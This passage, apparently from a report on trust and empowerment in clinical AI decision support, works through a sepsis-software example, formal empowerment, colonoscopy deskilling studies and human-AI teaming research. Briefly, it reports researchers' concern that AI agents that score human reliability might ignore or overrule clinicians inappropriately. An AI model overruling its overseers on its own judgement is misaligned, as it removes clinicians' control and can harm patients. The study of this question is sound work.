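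The pharmacists answered all the questions at one time, so the study cannot show that trust came first. Using a system for months may also build trust in it. The pharmacists reported their own use. The stated response rate of 79.33 per cent does not match the counts, since 338 of 400 is 84.5 per cent. Xie and colleagues define trust as confidence in a system's reliability, accuracy and technical competence, which is closer to perceived trustworthiness than to a willingness to be vulnerable.

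For a hospital, the more important limit is that the survey did not test how accurate the pharmacists' systems were. Acceptance models explain why people use a system without establishing whether they should, so the same coefficients could come from pharmacists using excellent software or software that missed half of all dangerous interactions.

### Meanings of empowerment

In management research, empowerment usually means a state of mind. Gretchen Spreitzer's *Psychological Empowerment in the Workplace* (1995) divides it into four beliefs people hold about their work. *Meaning* is the fit between the goals of the job and the worker's values. *Competence* is her belief that she can do the job well. *Self-determination* is her sense of choice in how she does it, and *impact* is her sense that what she does affects the results. Sepsis software could strengthen some of these beliefs and weaken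 others. A clinician who sees patients recover after early warnings may feel that she has more impact, but a rule that she must treat everyone the software scores above 30 per cent would reduce her self-determination.

All four are beliefs, so a clinician can be mistaken about them. She may feel highly competent with software she misreads, or feel that her overrides matter when the pharmacy has been ignoring them.

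In human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, authors use "empowerment" more loosely. *Empowerment in HCI* (Schneider, Eiband and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 54 conference papers that used the word and found that they meant substantially different things by it. Some meant power over other people, and others meant the power to do something. The papers also differed on whether empowerment has to last after a person stops using the technology. For example, a clinician who recognises more cases of sepsis with the software will keep doing so without it if she has learned from it, but not if she has only been reading the number it gives.

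The European Union uses "empowerment" to name a policy aim and treats trustworthy systems as a means to it. It funds THEMIS 5.0 through a 2022 research call entitled "AI for human empowerment", which listed trustworthy hybrid decision support among the results applicants could work towards.

### Empowerment as a quantity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define empowerment as an amount of control, measured in bits. They wanted a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal, person or artificial agent, without first specifying its goal. For example, money gives a person more options whatever she wants to buy, and in the board game Othello, a player with more available moves tends to be better off.

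Their measure counts how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives. It uses *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. *Formal empowerment* is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and its later observations:

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent observes some time later. The probability of choosing action a is p(a), the probability of observing s after that action is p(s|a), and the overall probability of observing s is p(s). The sum runs over every combination of action and observation. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign the probabilities p(a) to the available actions.

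Suppose that the sepsis software has ordered antibiotics and the clinician can approve or reject the order. She later sees on the patient's chart whether the patient received them. If the choice is effective, approval always leads to antibiotics and rejection never does. When she chooses each option half the time, the overall probability of each result is 1/2, and the calculation is:

I(A; S) = ½ log₂ (1 ÷ ½) + ½ log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = ½ + ½ = 1 bit

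Any other split gives less mutual information. If she rejected only 10 per cent of orders, for instance, it would be about 0.47 bits. Her formal empowerment is the maximum, which is therefore 1 bit.

If the pharmacy ignores rejections and sends the antibiotics anyway, the patient receives them with probability 1 whatever the clinician does, so p(s|a) equals p(s), the logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0, and the result is 0 bits for any split. A legal power to override does not increase formal empowerment if it has no effect on the ward. If only half of all rejections get lost, her formal empowerment is about 0.32 bits, less than half of the original amount, because the fact that a patient received antibiotics no longer shows which button she pressed.

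Formal empowerment measures what the clinician could do. If she approves every order without reading it, the mutual information between her actual choices and the results is 0 bits, but her formal empowerment is still 1 bit because she could have rejected some. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls formal empowerment a measure of possibility, not of actual reward.

### What the measure leaves out

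The formula contains no goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare it with *individual power*, an alternative from earlier work by Heitzig and Potham. Individual power starts from a list of goals that a person might have and asks how likely she would be to attain each one if she pursued it:

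Individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability of attaining goal g, and ζ is an exponent of 1 or more that controls how much weight reliable attainment gets. When every probability is 0 or 1, ζ makes no difference. Giving the clinician two possible goals, that the patient gets antibiotics and that she does not, produces these values:

| What the clinician's choices do | Formal empowerment | Individual power |
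|---|---|---|
| "Approve" gives antibiotics and "Reject" withholds them | 1 bit | log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 |
| The patient gets antibiotics either way | 0 bits | log₂ (1 + 0) = 0 |
| A fault swaps the buttons, and the clinician does not know | 1 bit | log₂ 0, or minus infinity |
| The patient gets antibiotics either way, but the clinician can choose among 16 screen layouts | 4 bits | log₂ (1 + 0) = 0 |

With the swapped buttons, her choice still determines the result, so formal empowerment is unchanged even though she always gets the opposite of what she wants. The 16 layouts give her four times as much formal empowerment as a working override, although none of them affects the patient. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this second problem, showing that maximising empowerment leads to choosing an interface with broad but useless influence rather than one that lets people attain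 every goal they might have.

Klyubin and colleagues also deliberately count only effects that the agent perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon can see that a person is able to make a particular neuron fire, but this control does not count if the person never perceives any result. Likewise, a clinician who rejects an order at the end of her shift and never learns what happened would have no formal empowerment over the treatment, even though her decision changed it.

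The basic measure also omits how much effort an action takes and whether the person can tell which choice is better, both of which matter on a ward. A rejection that takes one click therefore counts the same as one that takes a page of written justification, and a visitor using the clinician's keyboard would have the same 1 bit as the clinician.

Formal empowerment is still somewhat connected to how people feel. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) links it to Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, the psychological harm people can suffer when their actions seem to have no effect. It also cites experiments in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

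### Use without trust, and trust without use

The clinician who follows a compulsory threshold uses the software without trusting it, yet the hospital's records would show complete acceptance. UTAUT can explain her behaviour, since Xie and colleagues count mandatory hospital policies as social influence. If she can stop the antibiotics by writing a justification, she keeps her 1 bit of formal empowerment, although she probably feels little self-determination. None of this settles whether the arrangement is trustworthy, because an unpopular threshold may save more patients than the clinicians' unaided judgement would, or it may expose hundreds of people to antibiotics they did not need.

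Physicians often trust AI without using it where hospitals have not bought the software. *How physicians embrace AI* (Cicin and Gürkan, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 414 physicians in Türkiye about their trust in AI and their intention to use it. Of these, 294 (71 per cent) said their institution did not use AI-based technologies. Physicians who trusted AI more tended to have a stronger intention to use it, but those without access to a system could not act on that intention. The researchers recruited participants online and by email rather than by random sampling, so physicians interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

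*Attitudes, perceptions, and factors influencing the adoption of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey of healthcare professionals in Saudi Arabia, found a similar gap, with 71.6 per cent willing to adopt AI but only 37.0 per cent thinking that their organisation provided adequate resources and support. Raising trust further would do little for those who are willing but lack support. Their trust is also no evidence about decisions made jointly with the software, because they have not yet made any.

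### A popular tool that weakens skill

A tool can be accurate, trusted and widely used and still make its users worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which endoscopists examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of 17,604 procedures, found that endoscopists detected at least one adenoma in 29.49 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 27.31 per cent without it. The software mainly helped detect very small growths and did not significantly change the detection of advanced adenomas.

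*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes in detail a study by Budzyń and colleagues of unassisted skill at four Polish centres that introduced detection software into routine practice. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without the software in the three months before its introduction (795 procedures) and the three months after (648 procedures). The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

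The Polish study was not randomised, so its findings may reflect a change in the patients instead of, or as well as, a loss of skill among the endoscopists. Once a centre has the software, staff may choose not to use it for certain kinds of patient, who may have fewer adenomas. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find a loss of skill. The trial followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

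| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced endoscopists did better with the software. After its removal, their rate was still above the starting level, but this difference almost disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for differences between individual endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03 compared with the first phase, where 1 means no change). The experienced endoscopists' rates did not change significantly in any phase.

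These results weaken the case for skill loss but do not refute it. For the experienced endoscopists, the closest match to the Polish group, the odds ratio after removal was 0.93, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would correspond to a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so the two intervals overlap. The studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish centres had just made it part of routine practice. Both studies are compatible with a moderate loss of skill in some settings, and also with no loss.

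A survey of trust or a count of logins would not reveal such a loss of skill if it occurred. Its effect on the trustworthiness of the clinician and software together would depend on how often she has to work alone. Suppose that she treated 60 of every 100 sepsis patients in time before the hospital bought the software, now treats 75 with it, and would treat only 50 without it. If the software is unavailable on one day in 20, the average over the year is still about 74, but patients who arrive during a failure are worse off than they would have been before the purchase. A loss of skill would also matter on ordinary days if it made her less able to notice wrong estimates, and colonoscopies without AI do not measure that ability.

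### A distrusted tool that helps someone object

Conversely, a tool can increase a person's power even though she does not trust it. Suppose the software lowers the estimate for the woman with the infection to 5 per cent, so the hospital takes her off close monitoring. She distrusts the software and opens the hospital's patient website only because she suspects a mistake. The website lists the information behind the estimate, including "no transplant", although she had a kidney transplant two years ago. She shows this to the clinician, who puts her back on close monitoring.

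Before the patient saw the page, nothing she did would have changed the decision, so she had 0 bits of formal empowerment over it. Seeing the page raised this to as much as 1 bit, provided that the staff act on a valid objection. Her low trust did not prevent this and may have helped, since a patient who trusted the estimate would have had less reason to check it. Her acceptance is also low, because she has no general intention to use the software.

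The page accurately showed what the software had used, so it was trustworthy for that narrower task even though the estimate was untrustworthy for this patient. But giving a patient more power does not guarantee a better decision. Another patient could use the same page to persuade a tired clinician to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

### Where empowerment belongs

Kioskli and colleagues state in the abstract of their framework that trust in AI involves human acceptance, performance and empowerment. They do not say whether these are parts, causes or results of trust. If acceptance is a part, a clinician trusts the software more merely because her hospital makes her use it. The three make better sense as things connected with trust. Good performance gives people a reason to trust a system, and in the extended acceptance models trust leads to the intention to use it. Empowerment has no fixed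 place in this sequence, since having control may make a clinician more willing to trust the software, while trusting it may lead her to give up control.

In the body of the paper, Kioskli and colleagues connect empowerment with trustworthiness instead. They argue that trustworthy AI must be designed to give users control and to be transparent to them. They also want evaluations of trustworthiness to include users' performance and satisfaction. Performance belongs there if the trustee is the clinician and software together, but satisfaction is closer to acceptance. A hospital that combined the two in a single score could raise that score by making the screen more attractive.

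In *Designing for trustworthiness, training for trust* (2021), an article about people who work with autonomous systems, Hynnekleiv and Lützhöft distinguish more clearly between trust as technology acceptance, operational trust and trustworthiness. In the sepsis case, these could correspond to the clinician's willingness to have the software on the ward, her trust in it while she treats a particular patient, and the qualities that would justify that trust. According to *Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a summary of the article, they propose transparency, training and design as ways to calibrate trust, but leave practical guidelines to later research. Their division does not include empowerment, but it shows why acceptance at purchase is weak evidence about trust at the bedside.

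There is a good argument for making empowerment a component of trustworthiness when the trustee is a human-AI pair. If a clinician using decision-support software has no control over the treatment, the software decides alone, and anything she notices about the patient cannot affect the decision. She can make the pair more trustworthy than the software alone only if she can act on what she knows and still knows enough to act well. Her control and skill are therefore properties of the trustee, just as the software's accuracy is.

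However, more control can make decisions worse. Suppose the software would correctly order antibiotics for 80 of every 100 patients who develop sepsis. A clinician with a working override cancels 20 of these orders by mistake and adds 5 for patients the software missed, so 65 receive treatment. Without the override, she would have 0 bits of control, but 80 patients would receive treatment. A person may also gain no power from trusting someone trustworthy. A patient under anaesthetic can do nothing, but her surgeon may still deserve her complete trust. Increasing one person's power can also reduce another's, for example if clinicians gain the right to dismiss patients' objections without review.

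These objections count against adding empowerment as a whole to the definition, but they do not apply to every part of it. An operator's effective control and skill belong in the assessment of a pair to the extent that they improve its decisions or protect patients when the software fails. A greater sense of meaning or a wider choice of screen layouts does not make the pair more trustworthy if every patient gets the same treatment as before, though the operator may have good reasons to want either. Patients' ability to object counts towards trustworthiness where it catches mistakes, but a hospital may owe them that ability even if it never catches one. This is a reason to keep empowerment as an aim in its own right.

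## What research on human-AI teams adds

If the trustee is a clinician and her software together, an assessment has to cover how the two work with each other. Psychologists have studied this question in human teams for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed their concepts to describe *human-AI teams*. These concepts help specify what each member must be able to learn about the other, and who trusts whom inside the team. The word "team" causes problems because researchers apply it to very different arrangements.

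### Whether the clinician and the software are a team

Tielman and colleagues define a human-AI team as at least one human and one AI agent who work towards a shared goal, have distinct roles and depend on each other in some way. They base this definition on work by Rix (2022) and by Berretta and colleagues (2023).

The clinician and the sepsis software clearly have distinct roles, since the software calculates a risk and she examines the patient and decides. It is less clear that they share a goal, because any goal the software has comes from the people who built and installed it, and their goal may differ from the clinician's.

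The dependence is mostly one-way. The clinician uses the estimate, while the software depends on her only to record details such as the patient's temperature. *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al., 2014), which presents a method for designing machines that work with people, distinguishes dependence that arises because one party cannot do the task alone from dependence that the parties choose because working together is more effective. The clinician could diagnose sepsis without the software, so she depends on it by choice.

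*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) quotes Berretta and colleagues' full definition, which is much more demanding. It also requires roles that adapt during the work, two-way communication, shared intentions, shared awareness of the situation, shared mental models and trust. The pair on the ward would not meet most of these requirements. The software's role never changes, and the clinician has no way to tell it that the patient looks well.

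O'Neill and colleagues also require the AI to have a considerable degree of independence in making decisions, as Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*. On their scale, a computer that only suggests an option has no autonomy, whereas one that acts unless a person vetoes it in time has partial autonomy. Software that displays 35 per cent would therefore not be a team member, but it would come closer to being one if it ordered antibiotics that the clinician could cancel. A hospital could make this change in a settings menu, and the change might make patients less safe, so meeting a definition of a team is not evidence of trustworthiness.

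### How much the label covers

Hughes and Habli collected 53 papers, reporting 54 experimental studies, that had "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They sorted the studies using a classification that psychologists developed for human teams, based on how members depend on one another, whether they can swap roles, who leads and how information flows. Five combinations of these features occurred at least three times.

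| Type | Studies | How the members work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One AI advises one person, who decides | Identifying dog breeds in photographs |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members have different roles and share the lead | A pilot, a photographer and an AI navigator photograph targets on simulated flights |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One member leads, and the two go back and forth | A person and an AI each control different steps in a cooking game |
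| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | Scoring goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | Several people and an AI agree on quiz answers |

The clinician using a risk estimate is an example of the "AI assistant" type. Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the AI in these teams is more than a tool, since the person makes the final decision and could do the whole task alone. They add that someone applying the criteria generously could find the qualities of a team member in a calculator or an automatic light. They calculate that counting only teams whose AI has unique capabilities and is perceived by people as a teammate would exclude 25 of the 54 studies (46 per cent), including all 18 of the "AI assistant" type.

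A finding from one row of the table may not apply to another. For example, a study of how players share the lead in a video game has little bearing on a ward where the clinician always decides. A small change in design can also move a human-AI pair to a different row. If the clinician could enter her own observations and receive a revised estimate, information would pass in both directions, as in the third type, and the hospital could not assume that tests of the one-way version still applied.

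The classification is approximate because one researcher did the coding and the search excluded papers that used related terms such as "human-autonomy team". Even so, recoding a few borderline studies would not change the differences between advising on a photograph and jointly flying an aircraft.

### What each member must make possible

A more useful question for a hospital is what the clinician and the software need from each other to work well together. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein and colleagues (2004) argued, among other things, that machines should make their status and intentions obvious, be predictable to the people they work with, and accept direction. Johnson and colleagues later built their design method around these three requirements, which they called observability, predictability and directability.

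*Observability* means that each member can find out the relevant facts about the other's state, including what information it has about the task. The clinician needs to see that the estimate is based on blood results from eight hours ago. The software, in turn, needs a record that she has already given antibiotics, or it will keep warning her about a patient she is treating.

*Predictability* means that each member can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. The clinician may not know how the software calculates its estimates, but she can learn that it tends to score patients too high after surgery. Klein and colleagues warned that making a machine more adaptable may make it less predictable. For instance, if the software adjusted its alarm threshold to suit each clinician, a nurse who worked with several clinicians could no longer tell what it meant when no alarm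 sounded.

*Directability* means that one team member can change what another does. A cancel button gives minimal directability. The clinician would have more if she could make the software ignore a blood result from a contaminated sample and recalculate. Tielman and colleagues report broad agreement that people must always be able to stop a system, even when stress or anxiety impairs their judgement, so testing this only in a quiet training room would not be enough.

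Members also need *shared mental models*, meaning compatible understandings of the task and of what each member contributes. The clinician's understanding can match or contradict the assumptions that developers built into the software, although the software does not understand anything in the ordinary sense. Suppose the 35 per cent is the probability that the patient will develop sepsis within a day, and the clinician reads it as the probability that she has sepsis now. Both could do their part correctly and still reach the wrong decision. *Trustworthy Hybrid Team Decision-Support Systems* (2022), a paper on groups of several people and several AI agents, likewise treats awareness of each other's strengths and weaknesses as crucial for coordination.

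A hospital could test each requirement. The numbers here are only examples.

| Requirement | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Show clinicians 20 screens, five of which rest on outdated blood results | They miss two or more of the five |
| Predictability | Give clinicians 50 past records and ask them which patients the software misjudged | They do no better than chance |
| Directability | In a simulated night shift, report a contaminated sample and ask clinicians to exclude it | The estimate is unchanged after five minutes |
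| Shared mental model | Ask clinicians what the percentage means and which patients the software does not cover | Their answers contradict the developer's specification |

These tests concern what clinicians manage to do with the software, unlike the EU and NIST lists of requirements. Passing all four would not be enough to make the pair trustworthy, because clinicians might see, predict and direct what the software does perfectly while its estimates were too inaccurate to help anyone. But a failed test identifies a specific way in which a competent clinician and accurate software could make bad decisions together.

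### The clinician's trust in the software

According to Tielman and colleagues, most research on trust in human-AI teams concerns a person's trust in the AI. To calibrate that trust, designers can try *trust repair*, which restores it after a failure, or *trust dampening*, which lowers it when it is too high. Researchers have studied dampening much less. On the ward, the software might dampen trust by displaying a warning that its estimates have been less accurate since the laboratory changed its equipment.

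To do this only when necessary, the software would need a measure of the clinician's trust in it. Her behaviour is an imperfect guide, since hospital rules may lead her to follow an estimate, and she cannot fill in a questionnaire after every patient. Even with her answers, trust and accuracy would be measured on different scales. If she rates her trust at 5 out of 7 and the software correctly warns about 80 per cent of patients who develop sepsis, it is not obvious whether she trusts it too much. Calibration is therefore harder to measure than to define, and Tielman and colleagues consider the method of comparison an open question.

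### The software's estimate of the clinician

An AI agent can also estimate how far it can rely on a person, which Tielman and colleagues call *artificial trust*. The agent stores a value based on the person's past behaviour and uses it to decide whether to rely on her. It does not need feelings or attitudes for this. Some designs for hybrid decision support already involve a similar estimate. A program that withholds its recommendation when the clinician is more likely to be right must first estimate how likely she is to be right.

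Suppose the sepsis software keeps a score for each clinician, based on the occasions when she rejected one of its warnings. If *r* of her rejections turned out to be right and *w* turned out to be wrong, a simple estimate of her reliability is:

R = (r + 1) ÷ (r + w + 2)

The added numbers give a new clinician a score of 0.5 and prevent a single case from moving it to 0 or 1. A clinician who was right in 14 of 20 rejections would score (14 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or about 0.68. Suppose also that the software accepts a rejection immediately if her score is at least 0.5, and otherwise sends it to a second doctor for checking.

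A poor estimate can be too low or too high. Among clinicians whose rejections are right 80 per cent of the time, about 6 per cent will by chance be right in no more than two of their first five, which gives them a score of 0.43 or less. The software will send their mostly correct decisions to a second doctor, taking that doctor's time from other patients. Among clinicians who are right only 30 per cent of the time, about 16 per cent will be right in at least three of their first five, which gives them a score of 0.57 or more. The software will then drop warnings without a second doctor's review, and some of their patients will go without antibiotics they need.

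More data would reduce these chance errors but would not remove other problems. A clinician who takes the most complicated patients may score lower than a less skilled colleague with easier ones. A score from day shifts may not apply to night shifts. The outcome may also not show whether a decision was right. If the second doctor overrules the clinician's rejection and the patient stays well on antibiotics, nobody knows whether the drugs prevented sepsis or the clinician was right that the patient did not need them.

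Tielman and colleagues call this last difficulty a lack of ground truth. A person's trustworthiness is hard to measure, so researchers have no standard for checking the machine's estimate. They suggest researchers could instead judge artificial trust by its results, such as whether tasks go to suitable people. On the ward, this would mean comparing patients' outcomes with and without the scoring system.

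They also report a concern that agents able to distrust people might ignore or overrule them inappropriately. They suggest that in morally sensitive situations it may be better to err towards trusting the human too much and the agent too little. This would protect good clinicians from unjustified checks, but it would harm patients when the software overrated a bad clinician. A clinician may stop cooperating with the software if she learns that it gave her a low trust score, but she cannot challenge a mistaken score if she never learns of it.

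If software treats clinicians differently according to such scores, the accuracy of the scores affects how trustworthy the pair is. A hospital that tested only the sepsis predictions would miss errors in the scores.

### Trust in the team as a whole

In research on human teams, *team trust* is the members' shared belief that they can rely on one another to fulfil their roles and act dependably, honestly and cooperatively. This idea is difficult to extend to AI. Tielman and colleagues take the framework in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) to imply that every member, including an AI, forms beliefs about the other members and about the team. They respond that nobody yet knows how to compare or combine these beliefs. A person and an AI could read the same newspaper article about a new colleague and rate her ability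 equally, but base that rating on quite different background knowledge. It is also unclear whether humans and AI can share a belief at all.

Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues note in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* that "team trust" commonly refers to one person's attitude to their team, which researchers measure with a questionnaire. They call this *trust in the team* to distinguish it from trust that emerges at the level of the team itself.

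One member's trust in a team can differ from the trust that the members share. Suppose a clinician works with a nurse and a software system and trusts both, but the nurse distrusts the software and silences its alarms. The clinician may have high trust in the team even though its members don't share a belief that they can rely on one another. Trust in the team can also be lower than trust in its members. A clinician may think highly of the nurse and the software but know that the warnings go to a screen that nobody watches after midnight.

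Even if every member of a team trusted the others, a patient would have little reason to rely on that trust. If nobody has checked the team's methods, its members can agree that the methods work even when they don't.

### An audit of the research

In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (September 2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues audited whether studies that use the vocabulary of human-AI teaming contain comparable evidence. They collected 419 records of papers, chose 86 to cover a wide range of arrangements, and read those in full. Based on titles, abstracts and similar information, 74 of the 86 had seemed to be direct or nearly direct evidence and 12 had seemed borderline. After the full reading, 36 of the 74 no longer counted as direct evidence, while four of the 12 now did.

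| Class | Papers | What the papers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 42 | Direct evidence from an identifiable arrangement of people and AI |
| Boundary | 23 | Help in explaining a mechanism or role, without direct evidence for the claim |
| Background | 13 | Reviews, concepts and theory |
| Context | 8 | Too little information about who worked with whom |

Shi and colleagues also sorted the 86 papers by the people involved. In 27, one person worked with an AI, and in 23, several people worked together as peers. Smaller numbers of papers covered workplaces, clinical or other expert services, classrooms and oversight bodies, and 19 papers fit none of these categories.

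The audit found 23 papers in which several people worked as peers. It gives no single count of papers that support claims about teams, but this figure is the closest, since Shi and colleagues hold that claims about coordination among people require evidence of people coordinating. Of the 23 papers, 20 used team-level terms such as "team performance" or "coordination", but so did 14 of the 27 papers with only one person, so a reviewer who searched for such terms would find both kinds of paper. The researchers counted the terms with a keyword rule, which does not distinguish papers that measured coordination from those that only mentioned it.

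In one medical study, endoscopists reviewed videos of growths in the bowel with and without AI support. In another, physicians and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive care teams. The endoscopy study is good evidence about how a doctor uses AI advice, but it cannot show whether AI helps a nurse speak up when a doctor is making a mistake. Likewise, in the running case, evidence about one clinician using a risk estimate may not apply to the ward team around them.

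Shi and colleagues warn that trust is especially prone to confusion of this kind. A study may measure trust in the AI, trust between human colleagues, trust in the mixed team or trust in the organisation that uses the system. These can influence one another, but they are not interchangeable. If a survey finds that doctors and nurses trust each other more after their hospital introduces sepsis software, that is not evidence that they trust the software, let alone that the software deserves their trust.

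Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This omission matters because an estimate's effect can depend on who sees it. If only the clinician sees it, it is private advice. If the nurse sees it too, she can question the clinician's decision to ignore it. If a manager sees it next to the clinician's decision, the manager can use it to monitor the clinician, who may follow it to protect herself.

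Shi and colleagues chose the 86 papers for variety, so the proportions do not describe the whole field. The classification also took judgement. Before the lead researchers settled the final labels, pairs of coders had agreed on the type of arrangement for only 9 of 16 papers in one comparison and 7 of 15 in another. Reading abstracts is no substitute for reading the full papers. The audit included four runs in which language models were given only titles, abstracts and similar information. All four runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, but 20 of those answers differed from the full-text label.

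### Teammate or tool

Those who call AI a teammate usually point to interdependence and shared goals. If the clinician and the software influence each other's actions while working toward the same result, findings about teams may help explain their decisions. Cohen and colleagues use the term *teamness* for the degree to which a human and an AI work as a team. Teamness is high when their interaction produces a decision that nobody could split into human and AI contributions.

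Suppose the clinician estimates the patient's risk at 20 per cent, the software estimates it at 35, and the hospital uses the average of 27.5. Each contribution is easy to identify, so teamness is low. Teamness is higher if the software's estimate prompts the clinician to re-examine the patient, and she then notices that the patient has become confused and decides to treat her. Teamness does not require the clinician to think of the software as a colleague. Cohen and colleagues argue that many critics of the word "teammate" confuse people's perceptions of an AI with what people and AI achieve by interacting. The evidence is mixed on whether those perceptions are related to what the interaction achieves.

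Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the word "teammate" for AI, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that AI systems should be treated as tools under human control. A tool bears no responsibility for what people do with it, so calling it a teammate might wrongly suggest that it shares the clinician's responsibility. Gao and colleagues also cite his warning that people could lose control of systems designed as teammates. He rejects the usual single scale from manual to automatic because it implies that more automation must mean less human control, and instead treats the two as varying separately. For example, sepsis software could monitor every patient around the clock while a clinician who can easily inspect and correct the software makes each treatment decision.

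Cohen and colleagues accept that warnings about the word "teammate" have some basis, since human-like features may lead people to see an AI as a teammate and expect too much of it. A human colleague checking for sepsis would mention a swollen leg that might mean a blood clot, but sepsis software would not flag it. A clinician who thought of the software as a colleague might take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

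Gao and colleagues take a middle position, calling AI a teammate but reserving the choice of goals and the final decision for people, however advanced the AI becomes. This fits poorly with their description of collaboration as a horizontal partnership in which humans and AI make decisions jointly, because a partnership is not horizontal if the clinician can always overrule the software. Their insistence on human leadership addresses much of Shneiderman's concern about control, but it also makes the word "teammate" less meaningful.

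### Humans as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) argues that people who work with opaque and partly unpredictable AI should see themselves as handlers, like those of working dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but she learns when it is likely to misbehave and is responsible for deciding when to let it off the leash. Wood applies the idea to medicine and warfare, though most of his examples are military.

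Wood concludes that familiarity matters more for trust than transparency. He points out that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. He therefore wants handlers to help train an AI system, try to trick or break it, and stay involved when technicians repair it.

Wood recognises several limits to the comparison. Networked AI systems can repeat one mistake in many places, and they fail because of bad data or programming errors, whereas a dog might fail out of fear. People can also become too attached to machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

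A hospital ward raises further difficulties. Hospitals often buy finished software, so clinicians cannot take part in its original training. Dozens of clinicians may use it, and an update can suddenly change its behaviour. Feedback is also worse. A handler usually sees when a dog disobeys, but a clinician who gives antibiotics may never learn whether the patient would have developed sepsis. Years of use could therefore make her more confident without making her better at spotting wrong estimates. Wood notes that owners who know their animals well do not always predict them well, and that prediction also needs some technical knowledge. The most practical part of his proposal for a hospital is probably the attempt to break the system. Clinicians could spend an afternoon searching past records for patients the software gets wrong, and then take the predictability test.

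Despite the comparison with dogs, Wood defends the word "teammate". He thinks handlers should view AI systems as collaborators because treating an unpredictable system like a hammer would be risky, though he does not claim that the systems are agents. Shneiderman's side could reply that people handle chainsaws very carefully without considering them colleagues.

### What the dispute means for trustworthiness

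If the software is a teammate, the party being trusted is the team, so a definition of trustworthiness has to cover how its members interact. This includes whether they can observe, predict and direct one another and, if the software estimates the clinician's reliability, how accurate those estimates are. The risk of treating software as a teammate is that patients and staff will credit it with goodwill that only the clinician can have.

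If the software is a tool, only the clinician and the hospital can be trustworthy in the philosophers' sense, and the clinician's control over the software becomes part of the assessment. The hospital then risks checking the tool and its user separately and missing how they work together.

Under the handler model, trustworthiness belongs to a particular pairing of clinician and software. Evidence that one experienced clinician works well with the current version of the software would not show that a newcomer does, or that the same clinician will after an update. This is the most expensive standard to meet, but it fits a ward where one clinician acts on 70 correct warnings and another, using the same software, acts on 30. A hospital that adopted it would test each new clinician with the software before her first night alone and retest everyone after a major update.

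## Reliance and the accuracy of joint decisions

The most obvious measure for a hospital that tests each clinician together with the software is how often their joint decisions are right. The hospital can't work this out from how accurate each of them is alone. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, reviewed experiments from 2018 to 2024 and identified 24 factors that influence how well people and AI perform together. The factors interact, often in non-linear ways, so improving one of them, such as the AI's accuracy, may not improve the decisions. Even a simple example shows how much joint accuracy depends on what the clinician does with the advice.

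### One hundred patients

Suppose a clinician has to decide for each of 100 patients whether to start antibiotics now, and the hospital can later establish the right answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, the software answers only yes or no instead of giving a percentage. The clinician makes a provisional decision, sees the software's answer and then makes the final decision.

Her provisional decisions are right for 70 patients and the software's answers are right for 80. If their errors are independent, the software is no more likely to be wrong about the patients she gets wrong than about anyone else. The patients then divide as follows:

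| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 56 | 14 |
| Clinician wrong | 24 | 6 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the clinician and the software agree about 62 patients, the 56 they both get right and the 6 they both get wrong. If she never changes her mind when the software agrees with her, the pair's accuracy depends on how she decides about the other 38. For each of these patients, either she or the software is right, but she does not know which.

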